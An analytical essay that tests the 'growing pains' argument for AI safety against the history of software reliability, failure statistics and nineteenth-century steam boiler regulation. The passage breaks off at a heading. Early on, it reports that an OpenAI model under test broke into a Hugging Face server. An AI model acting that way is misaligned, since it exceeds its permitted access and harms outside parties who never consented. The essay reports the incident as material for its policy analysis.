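# Does safety-critical software become reliable after early harms? The "growing pains" argument and AI

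## The argument that accidents come first and reliability follows

The growing-pains argument is that a new technology's early harms are a passing stage that leads to reliability, and that artificial intelligence (AI) will follow the same course. People who make it usually point to aircraft, cars and medical machines, which all killed people in their early years but which most of us now use without much thought. Many of these machines now run on safety-critical software, software whose failure can injure or kill people.

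Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a version of this argument on 15 September 2026 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. He said that some accidents are unavoidable with new technology and that the AI industry should learn from them as aviation did. According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), his models were the US Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. A report by 赵 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, adds that he attributed the safety of air travel to a culture of reporting, accumulated experience and federal oversight. AI companies can build a reporting culture themselves, but federal oversight depends on the government, and The News International noted that the Trump administration had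 little appetite for regulating AI.

Altman had just described how an OpenAI model being tested broke into a server at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* that Altman called it the worst accident OpenAI had seen. He later clarified that he was not equating the incident with a plane crash, which he called "a much worse thing", according to Financial Express. He meant that if the industry learns quickly from even small accidents, it may never face stakes that high.

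With that clarification, Altman's argument is no longer the usual one, that engineers learn what to fix from disasters, but that they learn enough from small accidents to prevent disasters. This can work where small and large accidents share their causes, as when the same misheard instruction could lead to a near miss between two airliners or a collision. It works less well where the causes differ. A company may learn little from a wave of AI-written scams about "a loss of control accident", which Constantin reports Altman naming as one of the two big challenges. Altman was "very confident" that his company and his industry could do this safely, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026).

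### Earlier versions

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made the comparison with aircraft ten years earlier. In a 2016 interview with Axel Springer's head, Mathias Döpfner, for the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, he said that talk of AI risk reminded him of someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. He said people developed planes first and took care of flight safety afterwards, and that nobody would have built a plane if safety had come first. He also expected machines to serve humans by default, "unless we really mess something up", as quoted from the same interview in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*. His account slightly oversimplifies the history. Much of the work of getting a plane to fly also keeps it from crashing, so no builder could have left safety entirely for later.

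Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued something close to this in 2023. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen traced the fear of AI back to the myth of Prometheus. Fire can burn down a city, he wrote, but it also keeps people warm and safe and underlies modern civilisation. In a public debate on AI risk, LeCun listed past fears that had not come true: Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and others thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. He mentioned the trains in reply to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had said that AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself.

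LeCun's examples are false alarms, such as the fear that a train's speed would suffocate its passengers. The growing-pains argument is about real harms, such as burst boilers and early aircraft crashes. A long list of false alarms is some evidence that people overestimate the dangers of new things, but it is not evidence about what happens after a technology has started killing people. The two arguments often appear together, but someone could accept either and reject the other.

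Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, gives a more careful account in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals. Hospitals ran X-ray machines without shielding, and many technicians had to have their hands amputated. Companies sold drugs without testing them. After each disaster people looked for the root causes and fixed them, and Crawford thinks this was "a reliable path to safety". Its one problem, he writes, is that people had to die before anyone introduced the safety measures.

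Crawford then describes how the order changed during the twentieth century, as the public came to demand care in advance. Manufacturers now test drugs before selling them, and builders must meet a code before anyone moves in. The developers of driverless cars have done far more safety testing than the makers of the first cars did. Crawford welcomes the change, but he also thinks concern for safety has become an obsession that has stunted nuclear power and delayed lifesaving treatments. If he is right about the history, the precedents don't show that AI must go through a deadly phase, because societies have been replacing that pattern for about a century. An AI industry that followed the more recent precedents would do much more of its learning before release. Crawford is less convincing on how reliably the old pattern made technologies safer. He cites a handful of familiar successes but gives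 no accident rates and doesn't count the technologies that never improved.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The growing-pains argument bundles together three claims:

1. *The accident rate falls with time.* This is a matter of record. One needs figures for harm and for use over several decades, and one has to check whether a fall lasted.
2. *The harms, and people's response to them, cause the fall.* A rate can also fall because foundries learn to make better steel, because a hospital stops using a machine on its hardest cases, or because an agency changes what it counts. Good evidence here would be a known accident, a finding about its cause, a change in design or rules, and then fewer accidents of that kind. A comparison with a country or company that made no such change would be better still.
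3. *AI resembles the earlier technologies in what matters.* No quantity of aviation statistics can establish this. One has to work out what it was about aircraft that let people learn from crashes, and then look for the same thing in AI.

Each claim can be true without the next. Airliners might have become safer mainly through better engines, with crash inquiries contributing little. Or the inquiries might account for nearly all of the improvement, and the method might still fail on a system whose makers cannot trace a bad output to a particular defect. Most of the disagreement about AI is over whether it resembles earlier technologies such as airliners. Those who see AI as a normal technology, one that spreads slowly through existing institutions, tend to accept that it does, while those who fear a single irreversible accident deny it.

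Zuckerberg's remark reads as a forecast that safety will come later for AI, as it did for planes. Altman's is closer to advice, since he says what the industry should do if it wants aviation's results. The advice is easier to defend but less reassuring, because those results depend on companies reporting their accidents and on someone acting on the reports.

### Counting harm

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in the design or code, from a failure, which is the wrong behaviour the fault causes in use. Suppose a programmer writes software that schedules insulin doses and forgets that 2028 is a leap year. The fault is there from the day of release, but the software has a clean record until it fails on 29 February 2028. A clean record can therefore mean that a system has few faults, or only that the conditions that trigger them have not yet occurred.

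Reliability is the probability that a system does what it is meant to do for a stated time under stated conditions. If a model of hospital pump has a reliability of 0.99 over 1,000 hours on a ward, about 99 in 100 of those pumps will run that long on a ward without failing. The figure does not apply to a pump in a moving ambulance, because the conditions are different.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and a system can be reliable without being safe. A cigarette lighter that lights every time is reliable, but it is unsafe if a toddler can work it. A lift that stops between floors whenever a sensor gives an odd reading is unreliable but fairly safe. The difference matters for AI because an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) may get steadily better at finishing its tasks while some of its ways of finishing them harm other people. Better task scores are a gain in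 reliability, but safety has to be measured separately.

To say whether harm is falling one also needs to know how much people use the technology. Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts harms, such as miles, flights, treatments or conversations. The accident rate is the number of accidents or deaths divided by exposure. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Flights | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
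|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| Year 20 | 20 million | 40 | 2 |

Accidents have gone up fourfold and the accident rate has gone down by four fifths. People who follow the news see four times as many crashes, even though each flight carries a fifth of the old risk. For the total number of accidents to fall, the rate has to drop by a bigger factor than use grows. With twenty times as many flights, that means a rate below 0.5 per million, and the industry in the table has only reached 2. A technology that spreads as quickly as AI could do more harm every year even as each use becomes safer.

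Whether an accident rate falls can also depend on the unit of exposure, such as miles or flights. If airlines double the length of the average flight and the risk per flight stays the same, accidents per mile halve. For AI, it isn't obvious whether to divide accidents by conversations, users or hours of unsupervised work. The rate of small accidents also isn't a direct estimate of the risk of a large one that hasn't happened yet.

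### Who pays for the early years

Even if the accident rate falls, it remains an open question whether the harm to early victims was acceptable. Altman addressed this in an interview with Politico in October 2026. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quotes him as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people having agency. He would not accept "really catastrophic risk", and gave a serious loss of control to AI as an example. *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he would turn down a deal that guaranteed no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with the technology. He also said it would be an unacceptable trade-off for a single laboratory to keep AI to itself and decide how to distribute the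 benefits.

So Altman would let society learn by trial and error from harms it can absorb, and would guard against the rest in advance. That distinction is reasonable, provided someone can tell beforehand which kind of harm an accident will cause.

He adds up the good and the bad without considering who gets which. Early aviators knew the machine might kill them and flew it anyway. The X-ray technicians had taken the job, but that was hardly consent if nobody could tell them what the rays would do to their hands. A pedestrian hit by an early car had not agreed to the risk, just as Hugging Face had not agreed to OpenAI's test. Many of those harmed by AI will be in the same position, because a scam or a hack can harm people who never used the product.

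The usual answer is that delay also has victims. Crawford's complaint about late medical treatments is an example, since patients who die waiting for a drug did not consent to the wait. This is a serious point, and it means that no policy avoids harm. But as a moral defence of early harm, it depends on how large the benefits are, and much of what the public hears about them comes from the companies selling the technology. It also depends on people learning from the early harms, which doesn't happen if a company conceals an accident or nobody investigates it.

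### The technologies that dropped out

The survivorship objection is that the argument draws all its examples from technologies that people still use. Technologies that stayed too dangerous tend to disappear, because people abandon them or governments ban them, and few conference speakers mention them. Suppose that twenty new technologies kill people in their early years, that eight of them become safe and stay in use, and that people give up the other twelve. Someone who looks only at the technologies still in use would find that all eight became safe, when the true success rate is eight in twenty.

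The argument's examples leave out hydrogen airships, leaded petrol and shoe-shop X-ray machines. Passenger service on hydrogen airships ended after the *Hindenburg* burned in New Jersey in 1937, and aeroplanes took over the routes. From the 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking. The additive worked dependably for decades while the exhaust poisoned people, especially children, and making it more reliable would not have made it safe. Shoe shops once used X-ray machines to let customers see the bones of their own feet. Regulators in many places banned these machines, while hospitals kept using X-rays and added shielding.

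Whether a technology appears to have overcome its early failures depends on how broadly it is defined. If airships count as aircraft, aviation's success obscures their failure. Similarly, AI as a whole could succeed while people abandon one kind of AI system as too dangerous, and that success would be little comfort to anyone the abandoned system had harmed.

The objection does not show that AI will stay dangerous. Picking out airships and leaded petrol to argue that new technologies never improve would be the same mistake in reverse. Defenders of the growing-pains argument can also say that the technologies that survived were not simply lucky. There are many more ways to build a bad engine than a good one, and engineers found the good ones by trial and error. That works for engines because people survive a failed attempt and can try again.

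The best reply is to accept that the usual examples are a skewed sample and to compare the successes with failures. This comparison begins to show which conditions go with improvement. A plane crash is sudden and visible, and it leaves wreckage that investigators can examine. The harm from leaded petrol was slow and spread over whole populations, with no single event to investigate. Shielding let hospitals keep the benefit of X-rays at a lower dose, but X-raying feet in shoe shops had too little benefit to justify much of a dose. These few cases suggest conditions but don't prove them. Steam boilers, airliners, cars and radiotherapy machines all survived, so their histories cannot give the odds that a technology with a deadly start will turn out well, but they can show what people had to do to bring the accident rate down and how long it took.

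## How software improves with use, and where the improvement stops

Many of the machines in these comparisons now run on software, which does not rust or wear out as boilers and engines do. A program's faults are all present on the day of release, and every copy has the same ones. When someone fixes a fault properly, it is gone from every copy that gets the update. Software should therefore suit the growing-pains argument better than boilers do, because people can turn each failure into a permanent improvement.

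### Why the predicted disasters did not happen

Computer scientists in the 1970s had good reason to expect software to fail. Professional programmers delivered code with roughly one to ten errors per thousand lines, and a single error could in principle disrupt a whole system. Critics warned about software in hospitals, aircraft, weapons and nuclear power stations. Many researchers thought the remedy was to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. By the mid-1990s hardly anyone had proved a large program correct. Telephone exchanges had nevertheless become much more dependable, while running on tens of millions of lines of code with thousands of updates a year.

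Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, had spent much of his career on proofs that programs are correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) asked why twenty years of pessimistic predictions had failed. He mostly credited ordinary engineering methods. Managers had learned to review a design at every stage, from specification to finished code, and to send it back if experienced colleagues were not convinced.

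Testing helped too, although a test can reveal a fault but can never show that none remain. Hoare argues that a good test checks the people and methods that produced the program as much as the program itself. When a part fails inspection in a well-run factory, engineers look for the cause on the production line, and a good software team likewise looks for the cause of a bug in how the program was produced. Teams also keep the tests that caught old bugs and rerun them after every change to catch regressions, which are failures that a change introduces into a system that worked before.

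Hoare also pointed to over-engineering. A civil engineer works out the worst load on a beam and makes the beam at least twice as strong. Programmers similarly recheck for conditions that should be impossible, or write "audit" programs that look for implausible records and reset them to safe values. Hoare reported that such audits had lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. A reset in a telephone exchange might lose a call, which hardly matters, but he noted that nobody could recommend the method for air traffic control. Some of the reliability he was explaining came from systems that could tolerate small failures.

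He credited academic research with better programming languages and habits, but thought proof itself had played only a small direct part. He relied largely on the experience of programmers and managers at firms such as IBM and offered few measurements, so his list is more useful as an account of what practitioners believed had worked than as a ranking of causes.

The growing-pains argument relies most on another of Hoare's answers, the removal of errors from products already in use. Hoare compared this to fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite you instead of draining the swamp, a method that fails with mosquitoes but works surprisingly well with programs. He suggested that a few bugs cause trouble right away and most hardly ever do, so programmers can fix those few and live comfortably with the rest.

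People use even a general-purpose program in much the same ways every day, so they exercise only a tiny part of what it can do. Once programmers have fixed the errors in that part, users rarely encounter new ones. The program's reliability therefore depends on users' habits as well as on the code.

### What the death count shows

To show that the danger had been exaggerated, Hoare cited Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, who had counted computer-related deaths. According to Hoare's summary, MacKenzie found several thousand, of which software errors caused "only ten or so", mostly by giving cancer patients the wrong dose of radiation.

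MacKenzie's own figures are different. In *Knowing Machines*, he estimates that there were about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths worldwide to the end of 1992, give or take 1,000, and attributes 30 of them to software error.

| Main cause, according to MacKenzie | Deaths | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction | 988, plus "tens" | A US warship shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew misjudged the aircraft's course |
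| Physical causes | 48 | Stray signals reprogrammed heart pacemakers |
| Software error | 30 | Two patients overdosed by the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine; 28 American soldiers killed when a Patriot battery failed to engage a missile |
| Too little information | 9 | A woman in West Germany killed her daughter after a mistaken computer diagnosis |

Hoare overstated the total number of deaths. He also understated the number caused by software error, apparently because he left out the 28 soldiers. By MacKenzie's count, software error caused nearly 3% of the deaths, while Hoare's summary implies a fraction of 1%. Both shares are small and Hoare's broad point still holds, but the count supports it less strongly than he suggested.

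MacKenzie's count was also rough. He worked mainly from reports that the computer scientist Peter Neumann had collected in a professional newsletter and an online forum, largely from the English-language press, and he thought these sources missed many deaths involving automated factory machinery. He also suspected that software errors were under-reported, because broken parts often survive a crash for investigators to examine, while software errors usually leave no such trace. Three disasters, each with more than 250 deaths, make up about three quarters of his total, so the count shows no clear trend over time.

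He also could not calculate an accident rate because he had no figures for exposure, such as the hours people had worked near robots or the number of computer-controlled radiation treatments. He could say only that computers were not yet a major cause of death. By comparison, road accidents in the United Kingdom alone killed 4,274 people in 1992.

Later lists do not settle the matter. eWeek's list of deaths blamed at least partly on software includes two airliner crashes, in 1995 and 1997, that killed 384 people in total. A jury held the maker of the flight-management system 17% responsible for the 1995 crash, in Colombia, and it is hard to say how many of that crash's 159 deaths should be counted as caused by software errors. Neumann (2015) warned that his own list, *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems*, left out many recent cases because keeping it up had become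 too much work.

MacKenzie found his low figure for software error puzzling, because if new software is usually bad, one would expect it to have killed more people. He quotes David Benson, a professor of computer science, who had asked on electronic bulletin boards for an example of a real-time system that worked adequately the first time outsiders used it in earnest. People proposed one candidate, and even that was controversial.

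MacKenzie's explanation is that designers didn't trust software. They were slow to put computers in direct control of dangerous processes, and when they did, they added mechanical interlocks, backup systems and containment. He calls this a self-negating prophecy, because engineers who believed that software was dangerous built systems in which it could do little harm. He adds that the reverse can also happen, when operators make a computer dangerous by trusting it completely.

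If MacKenzie is right, the small number of deaths is poor evidence that software had matured. Engineers may instead have kept immature software away from places where it could kill people. In that case, the good record depended on the interlocks and would not justify removing them.

*How did software get so reliable without proof?*, a blog post that borrows Hoare's title, makes the related complaint that whole systems became reliable, rather than the software alone, and that Hoare overlooked the human operators who keep them running. That seems fair, although operators also played a part in most of the deaths MacKenzie recorded. At one British hospital, staff spent nine years correcting radiation doses by hand without realising that the software already made the same correction, and about a thousand patients received too little radiation.

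### A model of improvement

Engineers call it reliability growth when the failure rate falls as people find and remove faults, in testing or in use. Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published one of the best-known models of it in 1979. In their model, a new program is expected to contain *a* faults, each remaining fault causes failures at the same average rate, *b* per week, and a programmer removes each fault as soon as it causes a failure.

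Let m(t) be the expected number of failures by time t. Each failure has led to the removal of one fault, so a − m(t) faults remain, and new failures arrive at the rate

dm/dt = b(a − m(t)).

Starting from m(0) = 0, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

and the failure rate at time t is therefore ab·e^(−bt). The rate falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, because fewer faults are left to find.

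Take a program with 120 faults and b = 0.05 per week:

| Weeks of use | Expected failures so far | Expected faults left | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 6 |
| 14 | 60 | 60 | 3 |
| 52 | 111 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 104 | 119 | Fewer than 1 | 0.03 |

The failure rate halves about every 14 weeks, so in two years the program goes from six failures a week to one in about 30 weeks. This model expresses the growing-pains argument as a formula. Models like it help a manager decide whether another month of testing is worth the money.

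They become much less trustworthy when someone extends the curve far beyond the data. If the program in the table kept improving at the same pace, it would reach one failure in a billion hours in less than seven years. Nobody should believe that, because the formula depends on four assumptions that real software doesn't meet:

- every fault is equally likely to show itself;
- every fix removes its fault and adds no new one;
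- people keep using the program in the same way;
- nobody adds new code.

### Rare faults

In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM tested the assumption that all faults cause problems equally often. He wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet troubled them. Using IBM's service records, he estimated how often each fault would cause a problem for a single user. About a third of the faults would each affect a user only about once in 5,000 years of running the program. A small number of frequent faults, which users found early in the life of the code, caused most of the problems.

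Adams concluded that removing those few faults brought most of the benefit. Once a program had been in use for several hundred months in total, the typical customer was better off fixing problems only as they occurred, because installing a fix takes work and may introduce a new error.

Hoare used the same figure of 5,000 years in a rough calculation. If users of a mature system report 100 new errors a year, each not expected to recur for 5,000 years, the code must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors. Programmers who fixed all 100 every year would need a thousand years to remove a fifth of them.

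We can see the effect on the curve by giving the 120 faults in the earlier example different rates. Suppose 20 of them each cause a failure about every three weeks and the other 100 each cause one about every 10,000 weeks. The program again starts with about six failures a week. After a year the 20 frequent faults are almost certainly gone, and the rate is down to about one failure in two years, which is better than the single-rate model predicted. But over the next ten years it falls by only about 5%. An engineer who had fitted a curve to the first year's failures would have expected the rate to keep halving.

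A rate of one failure in two years is excellent for a word processor but far too high for software that could kill someone each time it failed. Use would do very little to lower that rate.

### Bad fixes

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Zuoning Yin and colleagues sampled post-release bug fixes to four large operating systems (Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial product). Depending on the system, at least 15% to 24% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. For bugs that depend on the timing of tasks running at once, 39% of fixes were incorrect. Programmers who had never worked on the affected files before wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

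An error rate like that slows improvement but doesn't by itself stop it. If one fix in five leaves a fault as troublesome as the one it was meant to remove, the failure rate in the earlier table halves about every 17 weeks instead of every 14. A careless fix does more damage in a mature program, where it may replace a fault that would have caused a failure once in 5,000 years with one that causes a failure the next day. Once a program is mature enough, leaving a known fault alone can be safer than fixing it.

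The operating systems in the study were mature products with capable programmers, but the proportion of bad fixes was still well above zero. A team working on safety-critical software, such as the code in a pacemaker, would probably review its fixes more carefully.

### Changes in use

The Patriot failure in MacKenzie's table shows how a change in use can expose an old fault. Engineers designed the Patriot air-defence system to shoot down fairly slow targets such as aircraft. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used it against Scud ballistic missiles, which fly much faster.

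Patriot's clock counted in tenths of a second. To work out where to look for a target, the software converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the stored value was too small by about 0.0001%. Programmers had improved the conversion when they adapted the system for missiles, but they forgot to call the new routine at one place in the code. As a result, different parts of the calculation used slightly different times, and the gap grew for as long as the system stayed on.

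On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours, and its timing error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky and the battery did not fire.

Programmers had already found this fault and had sent out corrected software more than a week before the attack, but it reached Dhahran the day after. Army officials had not treated the matter as very urgent because they assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long without restarting it. A restart takes 60 to 90 seconds and would have cleared the error. Twenty-eight soldiers died after programmers had learned what was wrong but before the fix arrived, so learning from failures was not enough to prevent the deaths.

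Attackers deliberately use a program in ways that ordinary users don't. A fault that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years may be one that a patient attacker can trigger today. Hoare's comfort with the minor faults that remain in software therefore doesn't extend to security, where attackers search for them.

### New code

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security researcher Rescorla doubted that a program becomes safer as it ages. He studied records of published vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit) and could not rule out that people keep finding them in a given program at a constant rate for years. If so, the effort spent finding and patching them was doing little to improve the software.

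In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered him with better data on one system, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. Starting with the version released in May 1998, they traced 140 vulnerabilities discovered over the next seven and a half years. They searched the code's history to see when programmers had introduced and repaired each one.

Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the code at the start. Counting by release, developers repaired 39 of these old vulnerabilities in roughly the first two and a half years, 33 in the next two and a half and 15 in the last. The researchers found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports was falling. The old code got safer slowly. The median old vulnerability lasted at least 2.6 years, even though the developers were unusually attentive.

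They could not measure how hard people were looking, so a fall in reports might simply mean that fewer people were searching. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people submitting security fixes to Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Changes in the number of people working on security may therefore explain part of what looks like a change in the software.

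The other 53 vulnerabilities came in with code that programmers wrote or changed during the study. The first new release altered about 400,000 lines and introduced 14 of them, while the ten million lines already there contained 87, so the new code had about four times as many per line. The developers had removed many of the older faults in a large security audit before the study began, so these figures are not a fair comparison of old programmers with new ones. The difference is roughly what one would expect if code improves as people inspect it. Later releases varied a good deal, and some introduced no vulnerabilities that anyone had yet found.

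In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with time because developers found and removed old faults, but newer code did not necessarily start out more secure than older code had.

In these two cases, the benefit of experience stayed largely with particular lines of code, whereas the growing-pains argument is usually about a whole technology. A company that replaces its old program with a new one loses much of that benefit, even if the same people write both. Hoare described how, just as the errors are dying down, the supplier delivers a new version and the error rate "shoots up again".

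A stable design preserves the benefit because it changes so little between versions that experience with the old version still applies to the new one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the same principle to AI, where retraining a model can count as a repair. They argue that evidence of reliability is no longer valid once the model, its data or its tools change.

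### How much a clean record proves

Suppose none of these problems arises. A program has run for n hours without a failure, nobody has changed it, and people will keep using it in the same way. We can then calculate how much that record proves.

Let p be the program's true chance of failing in any one hour, and suppose that one hour is much like another. The chance of getting through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). If p were large, a clean record would be a remarkable stroke of luck. Statisticians often draw the line at luck of one in twenty, which gives

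e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

When a program has run for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n per hour. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free run this long would occur less than one time in twenty. After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, we can be 95% confident that the program fails no more than once in 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 hours isn't enough to establish that.

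Regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Setting 3/n equal to one in a billion gives n = 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Even a thousand copies running at once would need about 340 years. If any copy failed, programmers would have to fix the fault and testers would have to restart the count for the changed program.

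Two papers from 1993 considered whether this problem could be avoided. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put it in terms of belief. If someone starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, and then sees a program run for t hours without failing, the chance for that person that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so a thousand hours without failure justify no more than even odds on another thousand, and even odds on a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours first.

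Littlewood and Strigini then looked at other evidence, including reliability growth models, experience with similar products, the quality of the development process and formal proof. They thought this evidence could strengthen a claim, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They looked particularly at having separate teams each write the same program and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one to a modest standard and multiply the small probabilities together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and MacKenzie too notes that separately written programs can contain equivalent errors. Measuring how often the versions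 fail together would take about as much testing as a single program would.

Engineers know more about a program than how long it has run. They can read it, and if it is small they may be able to prove important things about it. Someone who has checked every line of a 50-line program has good reason to trust it more than its test hours alone would justify. But it is hard to turn that trust into a number such as one in a billion, and it gets harder as programs grow.

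The bound also limits only what people can know in advance, and doesn't show that software fails more often than once in a billion hours. A big enough fleet running the same software may eventually reach three billion hours in service and settle the question, but its passengers will have been exposed to any faults in the meantime.

Testing can support more modest claims. Showing that a program fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, which a hundred machines can complete in about four months. Suppose engineers then add a mechanical backup and run 30,000 successful trials to show that it fails no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the program and the backup fail for unrelated reasons, both will fail together about once in a billion hours. This arithmetic underlies the caution that MacKenzie described. It depends on the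 causes being unrelated, and a backup that relies on the same faulty sensor as the program is likely to fail along with it.

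## Steam boilers, the oldest comparison

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, thought engineers were losing the caution that had kept software's death toll low. To save money or weight, they were removing mechanical interlocks and trusting software to do the same job, as the makers of the Therac-25 had done. She found a precedent in steam power and presented the comparison in a conference paper, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992). She published it again in *Computer* (1994), and IEEE PSES reprinted it in its *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

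Boilers are a good test of the growing-pains argument because they killed people for more than a century before they became safe. Several countries also adopted them in the same period but supervised them differently, so we can compare places that acted with places that did not.

### Engines improved faster than boilers

James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). He opposed higher pressures because he thought boilers would explode. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. These engines strained boilers more than existing designs could withstand.

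Engineers soon learned a great deal about how steam behaves in a cylinder, but they knew much less about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion weakens one. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson blames this partly on poor science and partly on designers' assumption that operators would be careful and competent. Many operators had little training, and their employers wanted more work out of the engine. The historian Peter Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports that people often put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure. In one mill, a 12-year-old boy had sole charge of the boilers, with four storeys of workers above him.

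Recorded deaths from boiler explosions in Britain rose from 77 in the 1830s to 209 in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and wider use explain some of the rise, but Bartrip found that deaths also grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869. By this measure, high-pressure steam was becoming more dangerous decades after it came into use.

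One reason may be that people learned so little from each explosion. Until the 1880s the only official inquiry was a coroner's inquest, held only if someone had died. The jurors rarely understood boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. William Fairbairn, a leading engineer, complained that people often took this verdict "as a licence for a repetition of neglect".

### Two steamboat laws

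In the United States, the worst early explosions were on steamboats. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. After one disaster in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out why boilers burst.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the researchers ran experiments for several years and even blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But only 500 separate copies of their report were printed, and few people working on the rivers knew of it. An 1849 government report, of which 10,000 copies were printed,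 spread the findings more widely.

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. The law required two boiler inspections a year but did not say what inspectors should look for. The inspectors' only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

The law of 1852 was much stronger. It created a federal inspection service whose inspectors could order changes to a boat and license its engineers. Once a year they had to test each boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure, which the law capped at 110 psi. Each boat also needed a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew could not tamper with it.

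Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers, so for steamboats there is a real accident rate. Averaging their yearly rates over the periods before, between and after the two laws gives:

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 3.4 | 29 |
| 1839–1852 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.2 | 3 |

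The explosion rate had been falling since the 1820s, so later years would probably have been safer even without the 1838 and 1852 laws. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no measurable effect from the 1838 law but a large one from the 1852 law. From 1853 to 1860, boilers exploded at a little over a third of the rate that the earlier trend predicted.

I am less certain than they are about 1838. The explosion rate in their figures averaged about 2.0 in the eight years up to 1838 and 1.0 in the eight years after, and fitting a smooth trend can hide a drop like that. Still, it is hard to see how such feeble inspections could have halved the rate.

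The 1852 result also has a rival explanation. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers stopped when the boat did. In the years just before the law, many owners fitted a new pump that kept running when the boat stopped. Langlois and colleagues tested whether the rate had shifted in 1848 or 1850 instead and found no significant change. This favours the law as the explanation, although they had only eight years of data after it.

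The gap between the actual rate and the predicted one also narrowed. The actual rate was less than a quarter of the predicted one in 1853 and more than half of it by 1860. If the trend had continued without the law, steamboats would still have become much safer, but more of the people who travelled in the 1850s would have died first. Total deaths were still higher in 1860 than in 1825, at about 110 against 30, because people were travelling 55 times as far.

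The steamboat law did not cover factories or locomotives. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881) reported that 170 boilers had exploded in the United States the previous year, killing 259 people. Federal inspectors began work on locomotives only around 1912, some sixty years after the law. Aldrich's *Running Out of Steam* (2007) found that the inspectors sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, at a high cost, but that progress stalled after 1932.

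### Britain and the United States

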